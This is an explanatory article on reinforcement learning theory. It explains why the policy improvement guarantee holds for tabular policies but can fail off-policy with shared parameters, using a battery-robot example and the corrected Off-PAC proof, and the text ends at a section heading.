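# Why policy improvement guarantees can fail when states share parameters and the data come from another policy

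## What are behaviour policies, target policies and state distributions?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns how to act from rewards rather than from a list of correct moves. After each action, the agent receives a number that scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule for choosing actions, so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Reinforcement learning was used to build autopilots for acrobatic helicopters and the Go program AlphaGo.

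The policy improvement theorem, on which much of the theory relies, guarantees that a change of policy that looks better in every state is better overall. The theorem assumes that the algorithm can adjust the policy in each state separately, which is impossible in large problems. A policy for Go, for example, has a limited number of adjustable parameters shared across many board positions, so an update that helps in one position can hurt in another. The algorithm then has to weigh states against each other, usually by how often each one appears in the data. If a different policy collected the data, those frequencies can be the wrong weights, and the update can make the policy worse.

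### States, actions and values

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state, the probability P(s′|s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a numerical reward for each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so a state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

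Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, use the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. A pared-down version has two states, battery high and battery low. On a high battery the robot can search, which yields 2 cans per period on average and drains the battery to low with probability 0.4, or it can wait for people to bring it cans, which yields 1 and uses no charge. On a low battery it can wait on the same terms, or recharge, which yields nothing and leaves the battery high for the next period. (The textbook robot can also search on a low battery and risk running flat. The book also leaves the quantities as symbols; these numbers only keep the arithmetic short.)

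A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, written π(a|s). Let π be the policy that always searches on a high battery and that, on a low one, waits 90% of the time and recharges 10% of the time. The usual measure of how well it does is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast rewards lose weight with delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of one can per period for ever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

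The state value v_π(s) is the expected return for an agent that starts in s and follows π. Since the return equals the next reward plus γ times the return from then on, the two state values of the robot satisfy two linear equations:

v_π(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.6 v_π(high) + 0.4 v_π(low)]

v_π(low) = 0.9 × [1 + 0.9 v_π(low)] + 0.1 × [0 + 0.9 v_π(high)]

Their solution is v_π(high) = 12.8 and v_π(low) = 10.8.

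The action value q_π(s, a) is the expected return for taking action a once in state s and following π afterwards. On a low battery, recharging once gives 0 + 0.9 × 12.8 = 11.52, and waiting once gives 1 + 0.9 × 10.8 = 10.72. The advantage, q_π(s, a) − v_π(s), is how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that state. Recharging has an advantage of +0.72 and waiting one of −0.08, so the robot should recharge more often than it does. On a high battery, waiting has an advantage of −0.28, so searching, as the policy does, is better.

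### Learning from somebody else's data

Suppose a cautious, hand-written program has been running the robot for months. When the battery is high, it searches half the time and waits half the time; when the battery is low, it recharges 80% of the time and waits 20%. The program's log is the only data available, and an engineer wants to use it to improve π, which has never controlled the robot.

The hand-written program is then the behaviour policy, μ, which chooses the actions and so generates the data. The target policy, π, is the one the algorithm is meant to improve. Learning is on-policy when the two are the same and off-policy when they differ.

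On-policy learning is simpler, but it wastes data, because each update changes π and the algorithm can't reuse records from earlier policies. The usual remedy is experience replay, which stores old records and keeps learning from them. Graves, Imani and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings*, call replay a critical factor in the recent success of deep reinforcement learning, and it makes the learning off-policy almost by definition. An agent can also learn from existing records of a human expert or a conventional controller doing the task. Even when new data are easy to collect, off-policy learning helps with exploration. An agent has to try actions that look bad to find out whether they are, but its final policy should not keep trying them, so it makes sense to collect data with a more exploratory policy than the one being learned. An agent can also learn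 several target policies at once from one stream of experience.

The log is only useful if μ sometimes takes every action that π might take, a condition that Sutton and Barto call coverage. The hand-written program meets it, so an algorithm can correct for the difference in action choices by weighting each record by the ratio π(a|s)/μ(a|s). This technique is called importance sampling. When the battery is low, the weight is 0.1/0.8 = 1/8 for recharging and 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for waiting. The weighted average over the low-battery records then matches what π would do.

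The ratio does not correct how many low-battery records the log contains. Sutton and Barto treat a mismatch in actions and a mismatch in how often each state is updated as separate difficulties. The first affects every off-policy method, including those that keep a table with an entry per state, while the second matters only when a parameterised function replaces the table.

### Where the agent spends its time

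The limiting state distribution of a policy is the long-run share of time steps that the agent spends in each state when it follows that policy. Graves and colleagues define it for the behaviour policy as

d_μ(s) = lim_{t→∞} Pr(S_t = s | s₀, μ),

the probability of finding the agent in s after a very long time, and they assume that this limit exists. For the robot, where the battery level on day one stops mattering quickly, it does. The distribution d_π is the same thing for the target policy.

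With two states, the long-run share of time in each is easy to calculate, because the robot must move from high to low battery as often as it moves back. Under μ, the battery drops from high to low with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 per period and returns with probability 0.8. The balance 0.2 × d_μ(high) = 0.8 × d_μ(low) gives 80% of periods in the log on a high battery and 20% on a low one. Under π, the battery drops with probability 0.4 and returns with probability 0.1, so the robot would spend 20% of periods on a high battery and 80% on a low one. The robot and office are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the action probabilities.

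Such a distribution is also stationary, meaning that one more step of the same policy leaves it unchanged. Tasks that end, such as games, also have a stationary distribution if we treat the end of an episode as a jump back to the start.

The discounted visitation, η_π, is a different way of counting. It begins from a given start state and gives later visits less weight:

η_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(S_t = s | s₀, π), with t running from 0.

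The factor 1 − γ makes the shares sum to one. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) has the same formula for pairs of states and actions. Sutton and Barto suggest thinking of discounting as a form of termination. If the robot has a 10% chance of shutting down for good at the end of each period, η_π(s) is the probability that it is in state s when it shuts down.

Let the robot start on a high battery, with γ = 0.9. It reaches a low battery only from a previous period, so under π

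η_π(low) = 0.9 × [0.4 η_π(high) + 0.9 η_π(low)].

Together with η_π(high) + η_π(low) = 1, this gives about 65% for low. The same calculation for μ gives 18%.

| | Battery high | Battery low |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting distribution under μ | 80% | 20% |
| Limiting distribution under π | 20% | 80% |
| Discounted visitation under μ, starting high | 82% | 18% |
| Discounted visitation under π, starting high | 35% | 65% |

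The discounted figures give more weight to the start state, and a smaller γ increases that weight. At γ = 0.5, the low-battery share under π falls to 27%. The names of the two quantities vary across the literature. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the discounted one the "state occupancy distribution", and Graves and colleagues warn that some authors also call it the "limiting distribution", a usage they trace to the original paper on policy gradients.

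### Tables and shared parameters

The robot's policy needs only two numbers, one probability for each battery level. It is a tabular policy, which means it has separate parameters for every state, so an update in one state doesn't change the policy in any other. When a problem has too many states for any computer to list, the policy has to be a function of some description of the state, with a parameter vector θ much shorter than the list of states.

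A common choice is the softmax policy. It computes a numerical preference h(s, a) for each action and turns the preferences into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(h(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(h(s, b))

In the simplest version, the preference is a weighted sum, h(s, a) = θ · x(s, a), where x(s, a) is a list of numbers, called features, that describe the state and the action. A deep neural network can compute the preferences instead, in which case θ contains all the network's connection weights. The table is a special case of the weighted sum in which each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, so each parameter affects only one state.

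*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that the set of tabular policies always contains an optimal one, whereas a class of softmax policies on features or neural network policies may not. The clearest case is aliasing, where the policy's representation cannot tell some states apart, so the policy must give these aliased states the same action probabilities.

Sutton and Barto give an example with a corridor of three cells and an exit at the right-hand end. Every step gives a reward of −1. "Right" and "left" work as expected in the first and third cells but are switched in the middle cell. A tabular policy would learn to go right, left, right and exit in three steps, for a return of −3. If the three cells look identical to the policy, it has only one probability of choosing "right" for all of them. The best such policy chooses "right" about 59% of the time and has an expected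 return of about −11.6. Choosing "right" 95% of the time is far worse, at about −44, because the agent keeps returning from the middle cell to the first.

Full aliasing is the extreme case. More often, states share only some of their parameters. Suppose a policy has two actions, its preference for the first over the second is θ · x(s), and two states have features (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so they share the middle feature. A gradient step of size α that raises the preference in the first state adds α(1, 1, 0) to θ. This raises the preference by 2α in the first state and by α in the second. If the second action is better in the second state, the update makes the policy worse there. Unlike with full aliasing, some setting of θ gives the better action in each state, but the steps toward it can have side effects. Partial sharing is normal in neural networks, where nearly every weight affects the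 output in nearly every state.

### Three objectives

When states share parameters, there may be no policy that is best in every state, so ranking policies requires a single number, called an objective. Three objectives are in common use, and they differ mainly in how they weight the states.

The start-state return, J₀ = Σ_s d₀(s) v_π(s), is the value of the policy averaged over the distribution of start states, d₀. If the robot always begins the day fully charged, J₀ is v_π(high) = 12.8. J₀ is also the average of the expected reward in each state, weighted by the discounted visitation η_π, divided by 1 − γ. Under π the expected reward is 2 on a high battery and 0.9 on a low one, which gives (0.345 × 2 + 0.655 × 0.9)/0.1, again 12.8.

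The excursion objective averages the value of the target policy over the states that the behaviour policy visits:

J_μ = Σ_s d_μ(s) v_π(s)

For the robot, that is 0.8 × 12.8 + 0.2 × 10.8 = 12.4. The name comes from a thought experiment in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015), in which the agent is following μ and one imagines it switching to π at an arbitrary moment. The agent makes no such excursion during learning. The objective is convenient off-policy because the log already contains states in the proportions d_μ, and Degris, White and Sutton (2012) adopted it for that reason in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*. It also suits an agent that will launch π from the middle of some other activity. Graves and colleagues object that it is the wrong measure for an engineer who wants to replace μ outright, since the new policy will run from the start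 states and not from the states μ visited.

The average reward is the long-run expected reward per time step, J_ave = Σ_s d_π(s) r_π(s), where r_π(s) is the expected immediate reward in s under π. The robot earns 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.12 cans per period. This objective suits tasks that never end and needs no discount factor. Sutton and Barto prove that averaging the discounted values over d_π gives J_ave/(1 − γ), here 0.2 × 12.8 + 0.8 × 10.8 = 11.2, so γ does not affect how policies rank. This discounted average is almost identical to the excursion objective, with d_π in place of d_μ, but d_π changes with π while d_μ stays fixed.

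All three objectives use the true values of a policy, which a learning algorithm normally has to estimate. Off-policy estimates are known to sometimes grow without bound when the algorithm uses function approximation. The failure of policy improvement is a separate problem, because it can occur even when the algorithm has the exact values. *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (Imani, Graves and White, 2018) demonstrates this on a problem with three states.

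## Why is policy improvement safe when every state has its own parameters?

Suppose an algorithm knows the exact action values q_π of the current policy π and uses them to propose a new policy π′. Nobody has run π′ yet, so its values are unknown. The policy improvement theorem offers a test that needs only the old values. If

Σ_a π′(a|s) q_π(s, a) ≥ v_π(s) in every state s,

then v_π′(s) ≥ v_π(s) in every state s. The left-hand side of the condition is the expected return for an agent that picks one action with π′ and then goes back to π for good. The theorem therefore turns a fact about deviating once into a fact about deviating for ever. Sutton and Barto prove it for deterministic policies and note that it carries over to stochastic ones.

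The can-collecting robot's policy π recharges 10% of the time on a low battery. Let π′ recharge 50% of the time on a low battery and act like π on a high one. Choosing once with π′ on a low battery and then following π is worth 0.5 × 11.52 + 0.5 × 10.72 = 11.12, which is more than v_π(low) = 10.8. On a high battery the two sides are equal, so π′ passes the test.

### Unrolling the condition one step at a time

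The standard proof rewrites the left-hand side as a reward followed by the old value of the next state:

v_π(s) ≤ E_π′[R_{t+1} + γ v_π(S_{t+1}) | S_t = s]

The condition also holds in the next state, S_{t+1}, whatever that turns out to be. So v_π(S_{t+1}) is at most the value of taking one more action with π′ there:

v_π(s) ≤ E_π′[R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ² v_π(S_{t+2}) | S_t = s]

After n rounds, the old policy matters only through the term γⁿ v_π(S_{t+n}), which goes to zero as n grows. This leaves v_π′(s), the expected return of following π′ forever.

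When the robot's battery is low, following π′ for 0, 1, 2 and 3 periods before returning to π is worth 10.8, 11.12, 11.26 and 11.38, respectively. The value never falls as the number of periods increases, and it converges to v_π′(low) = 12.42.

The proof needs the condition to hold in every state that π′ reaches, no matter how often π′ reaches it. If the condition fails in even one of these states, the chain of inequalities breaks.

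### The same result as an equation

Let ḡ(s) be the one-step gain in state s, the amount by which the left-hand side of the condition exceeds v_π(s). Write r_π′ for the vector of expected rewards under π′, with one entry per state, and P_π′ for the matrix of probabilities that π′ leads from one state to another. Then

ḡ = r_π′ + γP_π′ v_π − v_π.

The values of the new policy satisfy v_π′ = r_π′ + γP_π′ v_π′, so r_π′ = (I − γP_π′) v_π′, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this for r_π′ gives ḡ = (I − γP_π′)(v_π′ − v_π), and therefore

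v_π′ − v_π = (I − γP_π′)⁻¹ ḡ.

*Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, 2013) proves this identity for any two policies, even when some gains are negative. The inverse equals the series I + γP_π′ + γ²P_π′² + …, which has no negative entries because γ and the transition probabilities are nonnegative. So if ḡ has no negative entries either, no state can lose value, which is the policy improvement theorem.

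The entries of the inverse have a concrete meaning. The entry in row s and column s′ is the number of visits that π′ makes to s′ when it starts from s, with later visits discounted. For the robot under π′ they are:

| Start | Visits to high | Visits to low |
|---|---|---|
| Battery high | 6.04 | 3.96 |
| Battery low | 4.95 | 5.05 |

The one-step gain is 0.32 on a low battery and zero on a high one. The value of starting low therefore rises by 5.05 × 0.32 = 1.62, and the value of starting high rises by 3.96 × 0.32 = 1.27. Starting high is worth more even though the policy there is unchanged, because the robot will run low later and then make a better choice.

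The identity gives a lower and an upper bound on each state's improvement. The series begins with I, so every state improves by at least its own one-step gain. Each row of the sum adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, so no state improves by more than ten times the largest one-step gain.

### Why the state weights drop out

Because no state's value falls, the weighted sum of the changes, Σ_s w(s)[v_π′(s) − v_π(s)], can't be negative for any non-negative weights w(s). With the start distribution d₀ as weights, this sum is the change in the start-state return. With d_μ, it is the change in the excursion objective. Even if the behaviour policy spent 99.9% of its time in a few states, the sum would differ but still not be negative, because no state has a loss to weigh against gains elsewhere.

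Policy improvement can't lower a weighted average of the state values if the weights stay the same when the policy changes. This guarantee doesn't cover the average reward, because its weights d_π change with the policy. Suppose the robot, at γ = 0.5, follows a policy that searches when the battery is high and recharges when it is low. The values of the two states are 3.33 and 1.67. Waiting once on a low battery and then following the policy is worth 1 + 0.5 × 1.67 = 1.83, which is more than 1.67, so switching to waiting passes the policy improvement test. The switch raises the values to 3.43 and 2. But the robot now never recharges, so it ends up on a low battery permanently, and its average reward falls from 1.43 cans per period to 1.

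### Why a table can always pass the test

When each state has its own parameters, the greedy policy always passes the test. In every state, it takes the action with the highest q_π(s, a). That value is at least as large as v_π(s), the average value under π, so the one-step gain is never negative. If all the gains are zero, π was already optimal. Policy iteration repeats two steps, computing the values and then acting greedily on them. For the robot at γ = 0.9, one round gives the policy that always recharges on a low battery, with values of 14.7 and 13.2, and no policy does better. In a larger example from Sutton and Barto, a 4 × 4 grid with a reward of −1 per move, a random walk has values of −14 or worse, and a single greedy step raises them all to between −1 and −3.

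Most modern algorithms take smaller steps along a gradient. For a tabular softmax policy, with one preference θ(s, a) per state and action, the update with state weights d(s) and step size α is

θ(s, a) ← θ(s, a) + α d(s) π(a|s) [q_π(s, a) − v_π(s)].

The bracketed term is the advantage, so the update raises preferences for better-than-average actions and lowers them for worse ones. The weight d(s) multiplies the whole update for state s and affects no other state.

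Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, proved that this update always passes the test. Before the update, the sum over a state's actions of exp(θ(s, a)) times the advantage of a is zero, because advantages average to zero under π. The update increases exp(θ(s, a)) for every action with a positive advantage and decreases it for every action with a negative one. The positive terms therefore grow and the negative terms shrink towards zero, so the sum can't end up below zero. Dividing it by the new sum of exponentials gives ḡ(s), and neither d(s) nor α can change the sign.

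For this reason the proof needs no limit on the step size, which is unusual. A gradient only describes the effect of a very small change, so a long step can overshoot under an arbitrary tabular parameterisation. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proved convergence for the softmax table with a step size of (1 − γ)³/8, which is 0.000125 at γ = 0.9. Laroche and Tachet des Combes removed that restriction for the softmax table and for the "direct" table, whose parameters are the action probabilities. They assume exact action values throughout.

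The robot's battery is low in 20% of the periods in the log, but it would be low in 80% of them under π. The update therefore raises the preference for recharging by α × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.0144α, compared with 0.0576α under on-policy weights. Learning in that state is four times slower with the log's weights, but the update has the same direction.

Multiplying a nonzero update by a positive number also can't make it zero. The stationary points, where the update is zero, are therefore the same for all positive weights. Degris and colleagues similarly note in a correction to their off-policy paper that the weighting doesn't matter in the tabular case because the algorithm updates each state individually.

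### Weights of 0.99 and 0.01

An example problem has two states, and the episode ends after one action in either state. In state A, "left" gives a reward of 1 and "right" gives 0. In state B, the rewards are reversed. State A makes up 99% of the data. A tabular softmax policy starts by choosing each action with probability 0.5 in both states, and the step size is 1.

The probability of the right choice passes 99% after a little over 50 updates in A and about 5,400 in B. After many updates, the remaining error in a state is close to 1/(2d(s)t), where d(s) is the state's weight and t is the number of updates. A state with a hundredth of the weight therefore still reaches the same accuracy, but needs about a hundred times as many updates. A policy that had to use one probability of "left" for both states could not reliably make the right choice in both, and the weights would determine which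 state it favored.

The general result has the same form. For the softmax table, Laroche and Tachet des Combes show that the shortfall from the optimal value is at most a constant divided by Σ_t α_t d_t(s), the total weight that state s has received, taking the worst case over the states that the optimal policy visits. If those totals grow in proportion to t, the shortfall shrinks like 1/t. The bound assumes a unique optimal policy and holds only after some unspecified point in training. The direct table reaches the optimum exactly after a finite number of updates, but the theorem does not bound that number.

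Weighting states incorrectly can even speed up convergence. In *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect exactly for one common mismatch. The gradient of the start-state return weights states by the discounted visitation η_π, but most on-policy programs count every visit equally and so use the undiscounted visitation d_π. With a softmax table, a constant step size and a single best action in every state, both versions converge to the optimum, with errors that shrink like C/t. The constant for equal counting, divided by the constant for the correct weights, is the average over states of η(s)/d(s), where both distributions belong to the optimal policy. Suppose two states have discounted shares of 90% and 10% and undiscounted shares of 70% and 30%. Equal counting then leaves (0.9/0.7 + 0.1/0.3)/2 = 0.81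 times as much error as the correct weights. If the two sets of shares are swapped, it leaves 1.89 times as much. Wang and colleagues found both cases in small simulated problems by changing only the start distribution.

### When a state gets too little weight

An update is still safe when a state has a weight of zero. The policy in that state doesn't change, so the one-step gain there is zero and the theorem still applies. But the policy there never improves, so the final policy may be far from optimal.

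Positive weight at every update is not quite enough either. Suppose state B's share of the data shrinks as 1/t², so that it gets 1/100 of the weight at the tenth update and 1/10,000 at the hundredth. These shares add up to only about 1.64 over infinitely many updates, and the probability of the right action in B stalls at about 69%. The exact requirement, which Laroche and Tachet des Combes prove both necessary and sufficient, is a coverage condition on states:

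Σ_t α_t d_t(s) = ∞ for every state s.

The condition that the weights α_t d_t(s) sum to infinity in every state is separate from the coverage of actions that importance sampling needs. The proof that it is sufficient is simplest with the direct table. Values never fall and can't exceed a fixed ceiling, so they converge. Suppose they converge while some state still has an action better than the policy's average. From some point on, every update moves probability of at least α_t d_t(s) δ/4 onto the best actions in that state, where δ is the gap between the best and the next-best action. If the weights sum to infinity, the total eventually exceeds 1, which is impossible for a probability. The condition is also necessary, because if the total weight on a state is finite, one can choose rewards with so small a gap between actions that the updates never add up to an optimal policy.

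With a table, off-policy data can be an advantage. An on-policy learner visits a state less as its policy commits to going elsewhere, and the weight on that state can shrink toward zero before the learner discovers that the state is worth visiting. Laroche and Tachet des Combes consider a state that lies h exploratory moves away from the current policy's path. If the agent explores with probability ε_t, it reaches the state with probability of about ε_t^h. For these probabilities to sum to infinity over all updates, ε_t must fall no faster than t^(−1/h). With h = 10, the agent must still explore about 25% of the time after a million updates. Their agent avoids this by keeping two policies, one that only exploits and one that only explores, and learning from a mixture of data from both. In their planning experiments, learning was too slow on hard problems when the weights only barely met the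 condition of summing to infinity, so they recommend that the total weight on each state grow in proportion to t.

### Learning from samples and estimated values

All of this assumes that the algorithm has the exact q_π and updates every state at each step. A real off-policy learner processes one state and one action at a time and has to estimate the values as it goes. *Global Optimality and Finite Sample Analysis of Softmax Off-Policy Actor Critic* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2021) extends the convergence result to that setting. Its critic, the learned estimate of the policy's values, is a table of action values. Its actor, the policy itself, is a softmax table. The actor's update uses importance sampling to correct for the action choices but does not correct the state frequencies.

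They also add a term that pulls the policy towards choosing all actions equally. The softmax update for an action is proportional to that action's current probability, so without this term an action that becomes very unlikely early on would barely be updated afterwards. The term's weight decays to zero so that the policy can eventually become deterministic. The critic learns fastest, the actor learns more slowly, and the extra term's weight decays slowest.

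The main assumption is that the behaviour policy, which may change during learning, changes smoothly with the actor's parameters, always gives every action some probability, and keeps visiting every state. Mixing a few uniformly random actions into any smoothly changing policy meets these conditions, as long as random behaviour alone would reach every state.

Under these conditions, Zhang and colleagues prove that the start-state return approaches that of the optimal policy. If we pick an update k at random from the second half of the first t updates, the policy at that update falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times k^(−ε), with a probability that tends to 1 as t grows. The exponent ε must be below 1/8, and a larger ε makes the probability approach 1 more slowly. The guaranteed rate is slow, since even at ε = 1/8, halving the bound on the shortfall would take 2⁸ = 256 times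 as many updates, compared with twice as many for the exact updates.

The theorem allows more than one optimal policy and a start distribution that leaves out some states. Earlier proofs for on-policy gradients required the start distribution to include every state. A policy that is optimal from every state is optimal from any start distribution. An off-policy learner can therefore work on a version of the problem in which any state can be the start, and with a table it needs no correction for the changed start distribution.

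## Which step of the off-policy improvement proof fails under function approximation?

When states share parameters, an algorithm can guarantee a non-negative one-step gain only on average over some distribution of states, not in every state. In 2012, Degris and colleagues published a proof that an average gain over the behaviour policy's states is enough to improve any differentiable policy. The proof contains an error, and many later algorithms use the update it was meant to justify.

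### The Off-PAC algorithm

Earlier off-policy methods such as Q-learning mostly learned action values and took the highest-valued action in each state. Degris and colleagues list three drawbacks of this approach: the resulting policy is deterministic, although some problems need a random one; finding the best action is hard when there are very many actions; and a small change in one action's value can change which action the policy takes. Their algorithm, Off-PAC (off-policy actor-critic), avoids these problems by storing the policy separately, as an actor with its own parameters θ.

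At each step the behaviour policy μ chooses an action a in state s, and the agent receives a reward r and lands in s′. From its estimate v̂ of the state values, the critic computes the error

δ = r + γv̂(s′) − v̂(s),

which is positive when the step turned out better than the critic predicted. In its simplest version, the actor's update is then

θ ← θ + α ρ δ ∇log π(a|s), with ρ = π(a|s)/μ(a|s).

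A positive δ makes the action more likely. The ratio ρ is the importance sampling weight. It leaves the state frequencies uncorrected, so each state counts in proportion to d_μ(s). If the critic is exact, the average update is the sum over states of d_μ(s) g(s), where

g(s) = Σ_a ∇π(a|s) q_π(s, a).

The weights d_μ(s) are also those of the excursion objective, J_μ, which Off-PAC is meant to raise.

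### The term that Off-PAC drops

The distribution d_μ doesn't depend on θ, so only the policy and its action values change when θ changes. The product rule gives

∇J_μ = Σ_s d_μ(s) Σ_a [∇π(a|s) q_π(s, a) + π(a|s) ∇q_π(s, a)].

The term with ∇π measures the effect of choosing differently now and returning to the old policy afterwards. The term with ∇q_π measures how the value of each action changes because the agent will also choose differently later. To estimate the second term from a log, an algorithm would have to work out how a policy that never ran would behave over many future steps. Degris and colleagues judged this too difficult for an algorithm that learns one step at a time and left the term out. The remaining term is the average of g(s) under d_μ, which Graves and colleagues call the semi-gradient because it is only part of the gradient.

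The missing part of the gradient can be large. For the can-collecting robot, with the log of the hand-written program and the policy π that recharges 10% of the time on a low battery, the derivative of J_μ with respect to the recharging probability is 5.53. The semi-gradient is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, where 0.2 is the low battery's share of the log and 0.8 is the difference between the two action values. Off-PAC drops 97% of the gradient in this example. This only slows learning, because the robot's policy is a table and the derivative and semi-gradient are both positive.

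### The theorems as first published

Degris and colleagues offered two theorems to justify the omission. After one update, the parameters are θ′ = θ + α Σ_s d_μ(s) g(s).

According to Theorem 1, on policy improvement, for any θ there is some ε > 0 such that J_μ(θ′) ≥ J_μ(θ) for every step size α between 0 and ε. The theorem also includes the claim that no state's value decreases if the policy is tabular.

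Theorem 2 compares the set Z of parameters where the true gradient is zero with the set Z̃ where the semi-gradient is zero. Degris and colleagues claimed that if the critic can represent the value function, every point of Z is also in Z̃, and for a tabular policy the two sets are equal. They added that any extra points in Z̃ have a lower J_μ than every point in Z, so restarting the algorithm from random parameters should help it avoid them.

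They also argued informally that Z and Z̃ should be close outside the tabular case if each parameter affects only a few states, or if γ is small. With a small γ, a policy change mostly affects action values in nearby states.

### Where the proof breaks

Write π′ for the policy with parameters θ′. The proof of Theorem 1 begins with the inequality

J_μ(θ) = Σ_s d_μ(s) Σ_a π(a|s) q_π(s, a) ≤ Σ_s d_μ(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) q_π(s, a).

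This inequality is correct. The right-hand side uses the old action values, and the semi-gradient is its exact gradient when those values are held fixed, so a small enough step can't lower it. The inequality means that the one-step gain ḡ(s), averaged over d_μ, is at least zero.

The proof then writes out the action value as a reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With S_t drawn from d_μ and all actions chosen by π′, the right-hand side becomes

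E[R_{t+1} + γv_π(S_{t+1})],

and the next line claims that this is at most

E[R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²v_π(S_{t+2})].

This step fails. It copies the unrolling from the tabular proof, where v_π(S_{t+1}) is at most the value of taking one more action with π′. Under function approximation, the step requires the average of ḡ over the next states S_{t+1} to be non-negative. Those states come from drawing a state from d_μ and taking one step with π′. Their distribution generally differs from d_μ, which is stationary under μ but not necessarily under π′. An average that is positive under d_μ can be negative under the new distribution if states where ḡ is negative become more common. In the tabular case ḡ is never negative, so the change of distribution doesn't matter.

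Each later line of the proof needs the same inequality to hold after one more step of π′, and the line after k steps has weight γᵏ in the final result. The update guarantees only the first line, which has weight 1. The later lines have a total weight of 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99.

### A robot that cannot read its battery

Suppose the robot's controller can't see the battery level and has two commands. "Wait" works as before, while "go" makes the robot search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. The two states are aliased, so the policy π is a single number, the probability of "go", which is now 10%. The log comes from an operator who can see the battery and sends "go" 80% of the time when the battery is high and 8% of the time when it is low. As a result, the battery is high in 20% of the logged periods.

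At γ = 0.9, the exact values under π are 10.68 on a high battery and 9.80 on a low one. "Go" is better than waiting by 0.681 on a high battery and worse by 0.204 on a low one. The derivative that Off-PAC uses is 0.2 × 0.681 − 0.8 × 0.204 = −0.027, so the update makes "go" less likely. If its probability falls to 8%, the one-step gain is −0.0136 on a high battery and +0.0041 on a low one. The table shows how the average gain changes as the robot follows the new policy from the states in the log.

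| Steps taken with the new policy | Battery high | Battery low | Average one-step gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | +0.0005 |
| 1 | 26% | 74% | −0.0005 |
| 2 | 31% | 69% | −0.0014 |
| 3 | 35% | 65% | −0.0022 |
| Long run | 71% | 29% | −0.0086 |

The average one-step gain is positive in the log, as the first inequality requires, but negative after one step. The change in J_μ is the sum of the average gains after 0, 1, 2 and more steps, weighted by 1, γ, γ² and so on. This sum is −0.040, so J_μ falls from 9.97 to 9.93. Both states lose value, even the low-battery state, where the one-step gain is positive.

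A smaller step size doesn't help, because it shrinks the gains in proportion but leaves the signs in the table the same. The ε in Theorem 1 therefore does not exist for this policy. Repeated updates push the probability of "go" towards zero. The robot then always waits and J_μ is 10, whereas it would be 13.5 if the robot always received "go".

Theorem 2 depends on Theorem 1 and fails with it. Its proof supposes that the true gradient is zero at some point where the semi-gradient is not, and argues that a semi-gradient step from there would raise J_μ, which is impossible at a maximum. Without Theorem 1, there is no reason to expect the step to raise J_μ. The argument also assumes that the point is a maximum, but Z includes minima, since the gradient is zero there too. In the robot example, J_μ is lowest when the probability of "go" is about 4.4%, where the true gradient is zero but the semi-gradient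 is not. The semi-gradient is zero at 11.1%, where the true gradient is not.

### The correction

Hamid Reza Maei, who devised the learning rule that Off-PAC's critic uses, pointed out the problem. Degris and colleagues then added errata to the online version of their paper, acknowledging two errors and limiting the claims to tabular policies. The version in the conference proceedings has no errata.

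One step that can fail is the move from states drawn from d_μ, the behaviour policy's state distribution, to the next states. The inequality holds on-policy, but off-policy it might not hold unless the next states are distributed similarly to d_μ. The risk is greatest when the behaviour and target policies visit very different states and the policy's representation also aliases many of them.

The other error concerns stability. The published convergence theorem claimed that Off-PAC's parameters settle where the estimated semi-gradient is zero. To prove it, Degris and colleagues let the critic learn faster than the actor, so that the actor could treat the value estimates as almost settled. They also assumed that the transitions in the data were independent draws, which they called their least practical assumption. Their method of proof requires a stable point, to which the parameters return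 after a small disturbance. An algorithm that climbs a true gradient has stable points at the peaks of its objective. The semi-gradient is not the gradient of any objective, so Off-PAC is not guaranteed to have a stable point.

The robot's resting point at 11.1% is unstable because the semi-gradient lowers the probability of "go" when it is slightly below that point and raises it when it is slightly above. With several parameters, the updates might not settle at all. For example, an update in the direction (−θ₂, θ₁) moves two parameters in a circle around the origin. This update is not the gradient of any function, because no function can keep rising along a path that returns to its starting point.

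Value learning has a similar problem. The usual update moves v̂(s) towards r + γv̂(s′) and ignores that the target also depends on the critic's parameters. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) explains that this update need not be the gradient of any fixed objective, and that it can oscillate or diverge when the critic uses function approximation. Graves and colleagues have since confirmed that Off-PAC's semi-gradient is not the gradient of any fixed objective either.

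Both theorems remain true for tabular policies, where neither depends on the state weights. Degris and colleagues argue that this is still evidence of a "principled design". It is weak evidence for large problems, though, because the tabular proof depends on the absence of trade-offs between states, and a policy for a large problem has to make them.

Researchers kept extending Off-PAC after the correction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Convergent Two-Timescale Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Function Approximation*, list six methods that extend it, including the deep reinforcement learning algorithms DDPG, TD3 and IMPALA, and describe Off-PAC itself as convergent only in the tabular setting. Maei (2018), in *Convergent Actor-Critic Algorithms Under Off-Policy Training and Function Approximation*, had already questioned Off-PAC's convergence because the actor does not follow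 the true gradient. Also in 2018, Imani and colleagues published the exact gradient of J_μ for policies with shared parameters.

### Off-PAC did well in its own experiments

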